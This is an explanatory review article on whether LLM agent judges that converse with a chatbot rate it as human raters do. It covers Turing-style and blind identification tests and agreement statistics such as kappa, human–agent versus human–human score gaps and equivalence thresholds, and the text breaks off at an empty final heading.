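# Can LLM agents that converse with a chatbot rate it as human raters do? Turing-style validation and its statistics

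## Agent judges, human raters and the idea of a Turing-style validation

An agent judge is a large language model (LLM) that holds its own conversation with a chatbot and then scores the chatbot's performance. Developers use agent judges in place of people, whom they would otherwise have to recruit and pay for each new version of a product. The chatbot or assistant being rated is the system under test. A session is one conversation between that system and a rater, human or agent, together with the rater's score. A Turing-style validation tests whether agent judges rate as people do. Researchers collect sessions from both and check whether agents' scores differ from people's scores by more than people's scores differ from each other. The name alludes to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (Jung and Na,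 2026) reports such a validation alongside a study of 960 agent sessions. Its 32 agent judges did 15 tasks with each of two chatbots, and 43 people each did two of the same tasks with one of those chatbots.

### Why people rate chatbots, and what it costs

Developers can rarely check a chatbot's replies against a right answer because, as Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) explain in *Spot The Bot*, conversation is open-ended and has no single correct course. Automatic formulas for scoring replies had by then shown only weak correlation with human ratings, so developers ask people to judge chatbots.

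Researchers collect human ratings in several ways, and *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compares five. A person may rate each reply as it arrives or the whole conversation at the end, and may rate one chatbot alone or choose between two. In the fifth method, people compare conversations that chatbots held with themselves. Deriu and colleagues make a distinction that matters more for agent judges, between interactive evaluation, in which the rater talks to the chatbot, and static evaluation, in which the rater only reads output from someone else's conversation. Static evaluation is cheaper, but a rater who sees one reply at a time cannot notice that the chatbot keeps repeating itself. Talking to the chatbot exposes the repetition, but the rater must then keep up a conversation and judge it at the same time. The results can be poor. In ConvAI2, a chatbot competition,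 half of the conversations between people and chatbots were too bad to keep.

Human rating takes many hours even when raters only listen to conversations. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough internal estimate that a trained rater needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute spoken session on eight qualities. Three raters therefore need about 35 hours for a weekly batch of 100 sessions, while the model calls to judge the batch cost a few dollars. *SimulatorArena* (2025) still describes human evaluation as the gold standard for conversations of several turns, but notes that human studies are also hard to reproduce. This is a particular problem for a team that changes its chatbot every week and wants to compare ratings from one week to the next.

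### Judges that read

The transcript judge, an LLM that scores a finished conversation or answer it took no part in, was the first substitute for human raters to spread. The most influential evidence for it comes from the MT-Bench study. According to Maiorano (2026), in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 in that study agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Companies now use such judges to score far more records than a human team could. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a system that processes about 50,000 records a day. Four people labelled 12,980 records to check it, but each record got only one label, so the check cannot show how much those people would have agreed with each other.

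Raw percentage agreement can overstate a judge's reliability when most items deserve the same verdict, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two raters agree on a share P of the items and would agree on a share C by chance, kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68 between people and a transcript judge on whether an assistant completed its task, and 0.53 on the quality of the dialogue. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports 0.84 to 0.92, but on narrow yes-or-no subgoals and with ambiguous cases counted as agreement with the judge. This pattern fits *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh and Purwar, 2026), which found that the reliability of LLM judges on telecom and retail calls depended on which quality they were scoring and on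 the set-up.

People do not always agree either. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared the same 120 pairs of answers and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 (alpha is related to kappa but can handle more than two raters). They mostly disagreed about when to call a tie. People can agree closely when the scoring guide is tighter. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), two people scored 48 samples and came within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of them, while the LLM judge came within 0.25 of their average on only 68.8%. *PAST-Bench* uses the judge to grade large volumes but does not treat it as a replacement for human judgment.

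In all these checks the person and the LLM looked at the same answer or the same conversation. Agent judges remove that common ground.

### When the judge holds the conversation

A user simulator is an LLM that plays the user in a conversation, whether or not it also scores. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, point out that simulators now both produce the user's side of the conversation and evaluate it. Some designs separate these jobs. In Maiorano's case study, simulated users with a goal, a temperament (such as skeptical or impatient) and patience for two to eight turns talk to a commercial product, and a separate model then acts as a transcript judge, scoring the conversations. A full run costs $0.17, which Maiorano puts at 6,272 times cheaper than human evaluation, though the human cost is an estimate.

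An agent judge is a user simulator that also scores its own conversation. Jung and Na give each agent judge a persona with an age, an occupation and a personality profile. After every reply, the agent records a score and the reasons for it in a diary hidden from the system under test. The model calls for all 960 sessions cost $229, or about 24 cents a session.

An invented example shows what such a score measures. An IT expert and a novice both fail to log in to the same website and ask the same chatbot for help. The expert writes that the server has returned error 403 since a password reset. The novice writes that the site won't let her in. The chatbot tells both to clear their cookies and restart the browser, which is a sensible start for the novice but ignores the useful information the expert supplied. A neutral reader of both transcripts, scoring from 0 to 1, would give the expert's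 conversation 0.70 and the novice's 0.80. The expert is a hard marker who takes off 0.10, while the novice marks exactly as the neutral reader would, so he gives his own conversation 0.60 and she gives hers 0.80.

A score, in other words, is the quality of the conversation plus the rater's leniency, and the gap between two raters has a part from each:

gap = (0.80 − 0.70) from the conversations + (0.00 − (−0.10)) from the marking = 0.20

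Apart from slips, two people who read the same transcript can differ only in how they mark it. Raters who hold their own conversations can differ in both the conversation and the marking, and the scores alone do not show how much each contributes. The two differences can also cancel out. If the chatbot had picked up the error code and given the expert an exact fix, the neutral reader might have scored that conversation 0.90, and the expert, who usually marks 0.10 lower, would have given it 0.80. His score would then match the novice's exactly, even though they had different conversations and applied different standards.

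Jung and Na illustrate how personas can affect scoring with an expert agent and a novice agent that receive the same generic guide to an account access error. The expert scores it 0.4 and the novice 0.8. To test whether differences in the conversations also affected the scores, they had an LLM, GLM-5, score all 960 transcripts without the personas or the original scores. The agents had averaged 0.807 as experts and 0.837 as novices, while GLM-5 gave the same two groups 0.909 and 0.934. The paper does not calculate the gaps, which are 0.030 for the agents and 0.025 for GLM-5. Most of the gap remained when one model scored every transcript, so the experts had probably drawn weaker responses from the system under test. This evidence is limited because GLM-5 had played the agent judges in half of the sessions, and because technical detail in a transcript shows that an expert wrote it, which could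 lead GLM-5 to judge the reply more strictly.

Two human raters who each bring the same login problem to a chatbot will also have different conversations and judge them by different standards. Statistics like kappa require two ratings of the same item, but these raters share only the task. Researchers can still compare how far apart two people's scores are on a task with how far apart a person's and an agent's scores are.

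### From passing as a person to rating like one

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered hopelessly vague, with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. The machine therefore does not have to deceive every interrogator, because Turing's original test already used the error rate in a game between people as its baseline.

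Most modern versions replace the man and the woman with a person and a machine, and the interrogator has to pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy young person who uses slang, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. They took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, which is evidence that they could recognize an unconvincing machine. Jones and Bergen say the game measures substitutability, which is whether a system can take a person's place without the other party noticing.

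The name has since spread to quite different tests. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* notes that researchers use "Turing-style test" for imitation games in general, including the CAPTCHA, the puzzle with which a website checks that a visitor is human and in which a machine plays the interrogator. A Turing-style validation of judges tests whether a machine's ratings can pass as a person's. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, ask almost the same question: if an LLM joins a group of human annotators, can anyone distinguish it from them? Their "Turing Test for judges" uses a calculation instead of an interrogator. They calculate how closely each LLM agrees with three people over 1,994 answers and check whether the figure falls within the range of agreement among those people. Their LLMs are transcript judges, which compare written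 answers with a reference and hold no conversation. Jung and Na's agents do converse, but their validation also replaces the interrogator with a calculation.

### What "match" can mean

Without an interrogator, the claim that agent judges match human raters can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

In one form of Turing-style validation, a reader sees a rating, perhaps with its written reasons or the whole conversation, and guesses whether a person or a machine produced it. The agent passes if readers can't tell. This blind identification test is the form closest to Turing's original test.

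Rating as human raters do can mean that an agent's scores differ from people's no more than people's scores differ from each other. To test this, the researcher computes the human–human difference, which is the average absolute gap between the scores of two people who did the same task in separate sessions, and compares it with the human–agent difference, which is the same average for a person and an agent judge. Han and colleagues show that a judge can meet this standard and still be distinguishable from human raters. Of the 54 LLMs they tested, 23 agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other, and four agreed with them better than that. Those four would stand out in a group of human annotators for being too consistent.

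It can also mean that swapping a person for an agent changes no conclusion. A developer deciding which of two chatbots to release cares about this above all. Suppose people give chatbot A an average of 0.80 and chatbot B 0.77, while agents give A 0.78 and B 0.81. The agents' averages are off by only 0.02 and 0.04, far less than two people commonly differ on a single session, but the agents still choose the wrong chatbot. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of failure in a real benchmark. They had 451 people take over the user's role in 165 customer-service tasks that normally rely on a user simulator. The simulated users were so cooperative that the assistant under test succeeded more often with them than with people, so a developer who relied on them would have overestimated the assistant.

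### The statistical terms

Most of the published evidence concerns the gaps between scores and is reported in four standard terms, which Jung and Na's own comparison can illustrate. For each of 15 tasks, they subtracted the human–human difference from the human–agent difference. The mean result was −0.013, so agents' scores were on average very slightly closer to people's than people's were to each other's.

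The standard deviation describes how far single values typically lie from the mean. The paper reports a standard error of 0.0143, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values. Multiplying 0.0143 by √15 gives a standard deviation of about 0.055, a calculation that does not appear in the paper. The standard deviation across tasks is therefore about four times the mean's distance from zero.

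A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true mean were zero. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Here p was 0.379, so if there were no true difference, more than a third of such studies would still produce a mean at least this far from zero in either direction.

A 90% confidence interval gives a range for the true mean, computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in nine out of ten repetitions of a study. For the 15 tasks, the interval runs from −0.038 to 0.012. The low end would mean that agents are 0.038 closer to people than people are to each other, and the high end that they are 0.012 further away. No formula can determine whether 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 is too small to matter. The researcher has to judge that, and an equivalence test requires making the judgment explicit.

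## Blind tests of whether a rater is a person or a machine

The organizer of a blind identification test chooses how much of a rater's work the guesser sees, from the score alone to the whole conversation, and hides names, layout and anything else that reveals the source but isn't part of the rating. The guesser can be a layperson, an expert or another program. The meaning of a pass depends on these choices, because an agent whose scores look ordinary may be recognizable as a machine from its first message.

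Jung and Na call their Turing-style comparison an "informal framing", and their study asked nobody to guess whether a rater was a person or a machine. After each task, they showed participants three diaries that agent judges had written about the same task. Participants rated how well each diary matched their own experience (3.07 out of 5 on average), and 41% said the AI had found issues they had missed. That wording suggests participants knew an AI had written the diaries, in which case this was not a blind test either.

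Scores alone would have given a guesser little evidence for telling people from agents. People's scores averaged 0.77 and agents' 0.80, a gap of 0.18 standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best rule would be to answer "agent" for any score above the midpoint between the two averages. On an even mix of human and agent scores, that rule would be right about 54% of the time (this calculation is not in the paper). When the guesser sees only one score, almost any rater with a plausible average can pass a blind test.

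### What counts as chance

If the guesser sees one human and one machine sample side by side and has to pick the human, random guessing is right half the time. Results are harder to interpret when samples arrive one at a time. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, ran a test of this kind on spoken dialogue, in which 397 people gave 2,968 verdicts on whether a speaker was human or a machine. They treat a system as indistinguishable from a person if listeners take it for human more than half the time. All nine of their speech systems fell well short of this threshold, with listeners taking them for human 7% to 31% of the time.

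The 50% threshold is too lenient, however, because listeners judged real people to be human in 87% of the English dialogues and 70% of the Chinese ones. If an English-speaking system reached exactly 50%, listeners would still do better than chance on an even mix of people and machines, answering correctly (0.87 + 0.50) / 2 = 68.5% of the time. To pass, a machine has to be judged human as often as real people are, and the test must include real people to measure that rate.

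### Experts who grade without knowing the source

Blind grading also hides the source, but graders judge the quality of the work rather than guess who produced it. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used blind grading to evaluate MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. An earlier evaluation without blinding had been hard to interpret, partly because the experts disagreed about the best treatment and might have been biased.

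For the new study, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case had ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, five from members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, one each from a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had received. The researchers put all 100 prescriptions into a standard format, shuffled them and sent them to eight specialists at other institutions. The specialists did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. They wrote their own recommendation for each case, then classified every prescription as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

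Specialists found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of 80 ratings, the highest figure of the ten prescribers. The faculty members averaged 55.5% and the student got 30%. The student's low score shows that the graders could still recognize weak prescriptions in the standard format. MYCIN led the best faculty member by only 52 acceptable ratings to 50, and with just ten cases, a different selection could easily have reversed their order. The evidence supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists on hard cases.

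Researchers still use this design. In *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists*, physicians agreed with a program's first choice of antibiotic about half the time. Where they differed, a blinded external panel mostly preferred the program's choice. *ToolTurns* applied blind grading to conversation. Its annotators compared a simulated user's original messages with automatically revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision in 63.3% of 120 pairs. The design would also suit agent judges well. Experts could read a conversation with a chatbot, then grade the scores and reasons that people and agents had given it.

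### When the machine does the guessing

Watt (1996), in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, argued that the Turing test depends on the observer's "naive psychology", the evolved ability to understand other people, which also inclines observers to see minds in machines. Watt's inverted test makes the machine the observer. According to *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), the machine passes if it can distinguish people from the machines that human observers detect, but not from the machines that fool human observers. A developer who replaces human raters with agents similarly wants the verdicts people would have given, including their mistakes.

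Rathi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge 500 transcripts of earlier Turing tests, half with a human witness and half with an AI. They also ran a displaced test, in which 109 students read the same transcripts but could not question the witness. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) repeated both tests with new transcripts. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party games. For each pair, the models had to pick the conversation with the human witness. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a judge who always gives the same answer.

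| Study | Judge | Accuracy | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and colleagues, 2024 | People who questioned the witness | 64.8% | 50% |
| | People who read the transcript | 48.6% | 50% |
| | GPT-4 | 36.4% | 50% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 31.4% | 50% |
| Rathi and colleagues, 2025 | People who questioned the witness | 64% | 64% |
| | People who read the transcript | 60% | about 64% |
| Hager and colleagues | GPTZero, a commercial AI detector | 89.4% | 50% |
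| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 50% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 50% |
| | People who questioned the witnesses | 54.6% | 50% |

GPT-4's verdicts depended on whether the witness was a person or a machine, even though only 36.4% of them were correct. It judged only 34.8% of real people to be human, compared with 70.9% of the transcripts from the most convincing GPT-4 witness. Reversing all its verdicts would have given 63.6% accuracy. Accuracy well above or well below 50% is therefore evidence of a difference.

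When Rathi and colleagues drew readers and questioners from the same student population, the gap between them shrank to four points and was no longer significant. GPT-4o, their LLM judge, still did significantly worse than either group. The 2024 results, which seemed to show that reading is much harder than questioning, had compared student readers with questioners recruited through social media.

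The questioners' 64% accuracy does not by itself show skill, because 395 of the 616 games had an AI witness and a judge who always answered "AI" would also have scored 64%. The questioners did have some skill. They recognized 71% of the people and 60% of the machines, which averages to 65.5%, while a judge who ignored the evidence would average 50%. Anyone who runs an identification test on raters should report the two rates separately.

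By 2026 the best LLMs were far better than people at this task, so they were too accurate to pass Watt's version of the test. Hager and colleagues caution that these models are newer than the witnesses they judged and may have been trained on similar output. Scores fell sharply when the witness was told to act as an introverted college student, from 95.8% to 59.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 68.5% to 39.9% for human interrogators. GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns typical of LLM text, held steady, but it scored only 59% against the 1960s program ELIZA, which both leading LLMs identified every time.

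Jung and Na's agent judges also have personas, so human readers might mistake their conversations for human ones even if a detector can identify them as machine-generated. A claim that agents are indistinguishable from people therefore has to specify whether human readers or a detector tried to distinguish them.

### Whether simulated users seem human

An agent judge plays a user before it gives its final score, so tests of simulated users apply only to the first half of its job. Several papers, including *SimulatorArena*, have tested whether user simulators can pass as human. In *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), four graduate students read the user's side of 300 conversations with an education company's support chatbot and labeled each user human, bot or unsure. Real customers took part in 75 of the conversations. The rest came from three simulators: one operated the website like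 a customer, one retrieved information through software tools, and a hybrid did both. The hybrid was 6.3% more likely to be mistaken for a human than the website simulator was, and 18.7% more likely than the tool-only one.

Those figures compare the simulators with each other. To pass, the hybrid would have to seem human as often as the real customers did. In a separate exercise, two annotators rated the simulators' human-likeness from 1 to 3, where 2 meant somewhat human-like but occasionally awkward and 3 meant indistinguishable from a real user. The hybrid again came first, but scored only 2.04 on shopping conversations and 2.26 on education ones.

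Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested their simulated user with ratings alone. Crowdworkers read 290 dialogues between the simulated user and a chatbot and rated how human each side seemed. The simulated user averaged 4.46 out of 5 and the chatbots 3.47, so Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that their simulator was convincingly human-like. But they did not include real users for comparison. It is easy to seem more human than a chatbot acting as an assistant, and readers who give a simulated user 4.46 might still immediately tell it apart from a real person.

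Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that direct comparison in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*. They trained a simulator with a reward that rose when an LLM judge found its messages as convincing as a real user's. People then saw a user's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one, and chose which they thought was real. Over 600 guesses on Reddit discussions, they chose the simulator's message 50% of the time, so they did no better than chance. On conversations with chatbots they chose it 57% of the time (± 5 points), so the simulator was detectably different from the real users because it was more convincing. Wang and colleagues had tried to discourage this by capping the reward, so that messages that seemed far more human than the real user's earned nothing extra.

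These three studies tested users' messages, and none of them hid whether an evaluation came from a person or a machine. An agent that writes like a customer may still give scores unlike any human rater's.

### Passing one test and failing the other

Grading an agent's ratings blind can lead to the opposite conclusion from guessing blind whether a person or a machine wrote them. Suppose an agent ends every conversation with "pretty good, bit slow, 0.8". Readers could easily take it for a hurried crowdworker, so it would pass an identification test, but an expert grading its work would find nothing about the chatbot's actual mistakes. If another agent lists each mistake, quotes the reply that contained it and gives a fair score, the expert would grade it highly. Most readers would still recognize it as a machine, because few people write in that much detail for low pay.

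Published results also show that being or sounding human does not always go with doing the task well. In the MYCIN study, the medical student got the worst grades. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5's Reddit messages covered much of what the real users had said, but they were so long and hedged that they read like an assistant's. Training a smaller model to match the content of users' messages did not significantly raise the human-likeness score an LLM judge gave it.

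Blind grading is more useful than blind guessing for a developer who wants to find a chatbot's faults, because it shows whether the agent's criticisms are sound. Blind guessing shows only whether readers would notice that an agent had replaced a human rater. A developer who wants to predict customers' ratings needs to compare the agent's scores with human scores, whatever the result of either blind test.

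### Message length and other giveaways

In an identification test on Jung and Na's conversations, a judge who always picked the conversation with shorter messages as the human one would probably do well, but would learn nothing about how the agents rate a chatbot. The human participants averaged 98 characters per message, while the agents' averages ranged from 214 to 293 in different parts of the study. The judge could also use style. Judges in the 2025 replication cited an odd tone, excessive formality and perfect grammar among their reasons for deciding that a witness was an AI.

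Whether to remove such giveaways depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that agents' ratings look like people's, the conversation is irrelevant, so the researcher can hide it and put the scores and reasons into a standard format, as Yu and colleagues did with MYCIN's prescriptions. Some clues remain in any format. In three cases, MYCIN's advice did not win approval from a majority of the specialists, and in all three the program had prescribed penicillin alone where many of them wanted a second drug. A specialist who knew of this pattern could have used it to identify the program, and removing the clue would have required changing the advice.

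Message length is part of the evidence on whether agents use a chatbot as people do. A longer message often gives the chatbot more information, which can change its reply and then the score. Shortening the messages afterwards would hide that difference and leave the chatbot responding to details no longer in the transcript. It is better to make the agent write briefly from the start, as Wang and colleagues did by penalizing messages much longer or shorter than the real user's. The researcher then has to compare the scores again, because the chatbot may reply differently to shorter messages.

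Li and colleagues removed giveaways of both kinds from their spoken dialogues. They evened out pauses and volume, which depended partly on network delays and recording conditions. They also discarded many human dialogues in which the speakers interrupted each other, because many of the systems could not interrupt. Interruptions are part of how people talk, so this made the test easier for the machines. All nine systems still failed, which makes the result more convincing. A pass would have applied only to conversations with few interruptions.

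If researchers remove enough clues, any machine can pass, since a guesser who sees nothing is right half the time. A sound test therefore includes an obvious machine that guessers should catch. ELIZA served this purpose in both displaced tests, where readers identified it 85% and 88% of the time. A test of chatbot ratings could use a crude agent that attaches the same stock remarks to every score. If guessers fail to identify that agent, the researcher has removed too many clues.

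### How many guesses it takes

Suppose a researcher wants to show that guessers' accuracy is within 5 points of 50%. The 5 points are a judgment, as any such margin is. The researcher has to rule out an accuracy of 45% or less and an accuracy of 55% or more, with a 5% risk of error on each side. If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, the study should succeed 80% of the time. The number of independent guesses it needs is

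n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.05² ≈ 857

The 1.645 is the point on the bell curve that leaves a 5% risk on one side. The 1.282 comes from the 80% target, which allows the study to fail 10% of the time because the result is too high and 10% because it is too low. The product 0.50 × 0.50 is the variance of a single guess that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and 0.05 is the margin. A margin of 10 points needs only 215 guesses. With 857 guesses, the observed accuracy must be between about 47.8% and 52.2% for the study to succeed. If the true accuracy is 52%, well inside the 5-point margin, that happens only about 54% of the time.

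Guesses about the same item are not independent, because an unusually convincing message fools many people. Wang and colleagues had six people judge each of 100 items, giving 600 guesses per condition. They report a 95% margin of error of 5.1 points for the Reddit test, whereas independent guesses would have given about 4.0. A study whose guesses are this correlated needs (5.1 / 4.0)² ≈ 1.6 times as many, which raises 857 to nearly 1,400. Wang and colleagues do not make this adjustment.

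The researcher also needs that many guesses for each kind of agent. In Hager and colleagues' data, human judges were right 68.5% of the time about AI witnesses without a persona and 39.9% of the time about those with one. An even mix of the two would average 54.2%, which is within 5 points of the 50% expected by chance, even though accuracy for each kind was more than 10 points away from it.

Jung and Na's 86 human sessions are too few for a test with one guess per session. A researcher could pair each human session with an agent session on the same task and ask one person per pair to pick the human. Even if exactly 43 of the 86 guesses were right, the 90% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 59%. Ten guessers per pair would give 860 guesses, but as in the Reddit test, guesses about the same sessions would not be independent, so the study would still be too small.

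## Human disagreement as the yardstick for agent scores

Comparing agents' scores with people's needs no guessers, but the result means little unless human disagreement is a demanding enough standard.

### The two differences

Suppose n people and m agents do the same task, each in a separate conversation with the system under test. The people give scores x₁ to xₙ and the agents give scores y₁ to yₘ. In symbols, the human–human difference (HH) and the human–agent difference (HA) are:

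HH = (sum of |xⱼ − xₖ| over all pairs of people) / (n(n − 1)/2)

HA = (sum of |xⱼ − yₖ| over all people and agents) / (n × m)

If three people give 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, the gaps between their scores are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, and HH, the mean gap, is 0.20. Two agents that give 0.70 and 0.80 make six pairs with those people. The six gaps add up to 0.70, so HA is 0.70 / 6 ≈ 0.12.

Jung and Na calculated both figures for each of their 15 tasks. HH averaged 0.201 and HA averaged 0.188. They also report an average gap of 0.143 between two agents. Every task has equal weight in the HH average, even though two tasks had only three human raters (three pairs) and the largest had ten (45 pairs).

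An average gap of 0.188 is almost a fifth of the scale, which looks poor without human disagreement for comparison. A conversation with a chatbot has no correct score, and when two people's scores are 0.20 apart, no agent can be within 0.05 of both. A developer therefore can't reasonably expect an agent to agree with people more closely than they agree with each other.

An agent can still do better than this limit, as four of the LLMs in Han and colleagues' study did. In the example above, the agents were closer to the people than the people were to each other simply because both agents' scores were near the middle of the group.

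### Earlier tests of the same kind

The comparison has a long history in medicine. For decades, drug regulators accepted a new version of a drug if the average response to it matched the average response to the original. *Individual bioequivalence revisited* (2001) explains that a stricter standard from the early 1990s, *individual bioequivalence*, was meant to ensure that each patient could switch safely. This standard compares how much a patient's responses differ between the two versions with how much they differ between two doses of the original.

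Barnhart, Kosinski and Haber (2007), in *Assessing Individual Agreement*, adapted the idea to measuring instruments and human observers. Their individual equivalence coefficient (IEC) is

IEC = (Q_new − Q_ref) / (Q_ref / 2)

where Q_new is the average squared difference between a reading by the new method and one by the reference method, and Q_ref is the average squared difference between two readings by the reference method. An IEC of zero means that switching methods adds no disagreement. Barnhart and colleagues suggest the US drug regulator's limit of 2.49, which allows Q_new to be up to 1 + 2.49/2 ≈ 2.25 times Q_ref.

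In one of their examples, two experienced observers and a semi-automatic monitor each took the blood pressure of 85 people three times in quick succession. The two observers agreed so well that the estimated difference between them was smaller than the variation in their own repeat readings. The monitor read higher on average, varied more and clearly failed the test. In another example, a manual and an electronic instrument for measuring the angle of the knee had a reliability coefficient of 0.961, where 1 is perfect, largely because knee angles vary so much between people. The squared difference between the two instruments was about four times that between repeat readings with the manual one, so the electronic instrument also failed.

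These examples use a stricter yardstick than Jung and Na's, because each observer's readings have to agree with the same observer's repeats. Barnhart, Song and Haber (2005), in *Assessing intra, inter and total agreement with replicated readings*, point out that agreement studies often have repeats from only one method, or a single reading from each. Jung and Na ran all 32 agents twice on one task, but no person did the same task twice. The correlation between an agent's first and second scores was 0.003, so the first score did not predict the second. If people's repeat scores differed by only 0.10 on average, the agents' squared gap would be roughly (0.188 / 0.10)² ≈ 3.5 times people's own, above the limit of 2.25.

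Radiologists use a similar test when they want to replace one kind of scan with another and have no way to establish the right answer. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, describe measuring how often readers agree when all use the standard scan, then how often they agree when one switches to the new scan. Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020), in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, subtracted the second rate from the first to test a shorter spine MRI protocol. This difference has the same structure as Jung and Na's HA − HH, with agreement in place of disagreement.

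The subtraction can reveal a problem that ordinary agreement hides. In *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests*, a semi-automated method agreed with manual measurement of the aortic valve 87.6% of the time, yet replacing an expert's manual measurements with it would have increased the frequency of disagreement by 1.7% to 12.2%. In some imaging studies, readers also repeat their own measurements. For *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, four readers measured children's hip X-rays twice, at least four weeks apart so they would not remember their first measurements.

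Omoumi and Obuchowski require the new method to produce the same types of disagreement as the standard one, as well as the same amount. Jung and Na's calculation omits the first condition, because averaging absolute gaps discards their direction. If two people's scores differ by 0.20, either may be higher, and the differences cancel out over many pairs. An agent that scores 0.20 above every person has the same average absolute gap, but its errors do not cancel out.

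### The rules for machine-scored essays

Testing companies faced the question of whether software could replace human raters long before chatbot developers did. Perelman (2024) recounts how, in 2012, press releases and newspapers publicized a paper that claimed machines graded essays as well as expert human raters. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) proposed guidelines for using such software in high-stakes tests. It treats agreement with human scores as one of several kinds of evidence, along with how the automated scores relate to independent measures and how they affect different groups of test takers.

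Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list the three numerical limits from that framework that testing companies commonly use:

- The agreement between machine and human scores, as a correlation or a weighted kappa, should be at least 0.70.
- It should fall short of the agreement between two people by less than 0.10. This shortfall is the *degradation*.
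- The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

Degradation corresponds to HA − HH. Jung and Na's main comparison has no equivalent of the limit on the averages, but they do report the figure needed to apply it. Agents scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than people overall, so they would have failed the essay scorers' rule. With only 86 human sessions, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance, so the failure is not conclusive. It still shows why the essay rules check averages separately, because the agents had passed the comparison of gaps.

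### How large an offset the comparison can hide

The *offset* on a task is the distance between the agents' average score and the people's average. HA depends on this offset and on how widely each group's scores spread. Jung and Na's three published averages are enough to estimate how much each contributes (the calculations below are not in their paper).

If people's scores on a task follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gap between two people is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. Working backwards gives the spread of each group:

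people: σ = 0.201 × √π / 2 ≈ 0.178

agents: σ = 0.143 × √π / 2 ≈ 0.127

The difference between a random person's score and a random agent's then has a standard deviation of

s = √(0.178² + 0.127²) ≈ 0.2186

With no offset, HA would be s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.174. The observed figure was 0.188, so agents and people were somewhat further apart than their spreads alone would explain. With an offset of b, the formula becomes

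HA = s × √(2/π) × e^(−b²/(2s²)) + b × (1 − 2Φ(−b/s))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An offset of about 0.09 on each task gives the observed 0.188. An offset of about 0.12 gives 0.201, exactly the human–human difference. Agents could therefore overrate the chatbot by 0.12 on every task and still appear to differ from people no more than people differ from each other.

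Jung and Na's average scores for each task provide a rough check. The agents' mean score for a task differed from the people's by 0.09 on average, ignoring direction. Some of that difference is chance, because the mean of a handful of raters will rarely match the true average. The mean squared difference was 0.0124, of which chance would contribute about 0.0066, given the estimated spreads and the number of raters. The remaining 0.0058 corresponds to a typical offset of √0.0058 ≈ 0.08, close to the first estimate. The agents' mean was higher than the people's on eight tasks and lower on six, which is why the overall averages, 0.80 and 0.77, are so similar.

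The estimate of 0.09 assumes bell curves and the same spread on every task, and neither assumption is quite right. A bell curve centred on 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.178 would put about 10% of people's scores above 1, the top of the scale. The shape may not matter much, because if people's scores were spread evenly over a range instead, the same 0.201 would imply a standard deviation of 0.174. Unequal spreads could matter more. Jung and Na found that agents' scores varied widely on some kinds of task and hardly at all on others, such as software development. Such differences tend to raise the no-offset figure above 0.174, which would leave less of the 0.188 for an offset to explain.

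### A judge that always gives the same score

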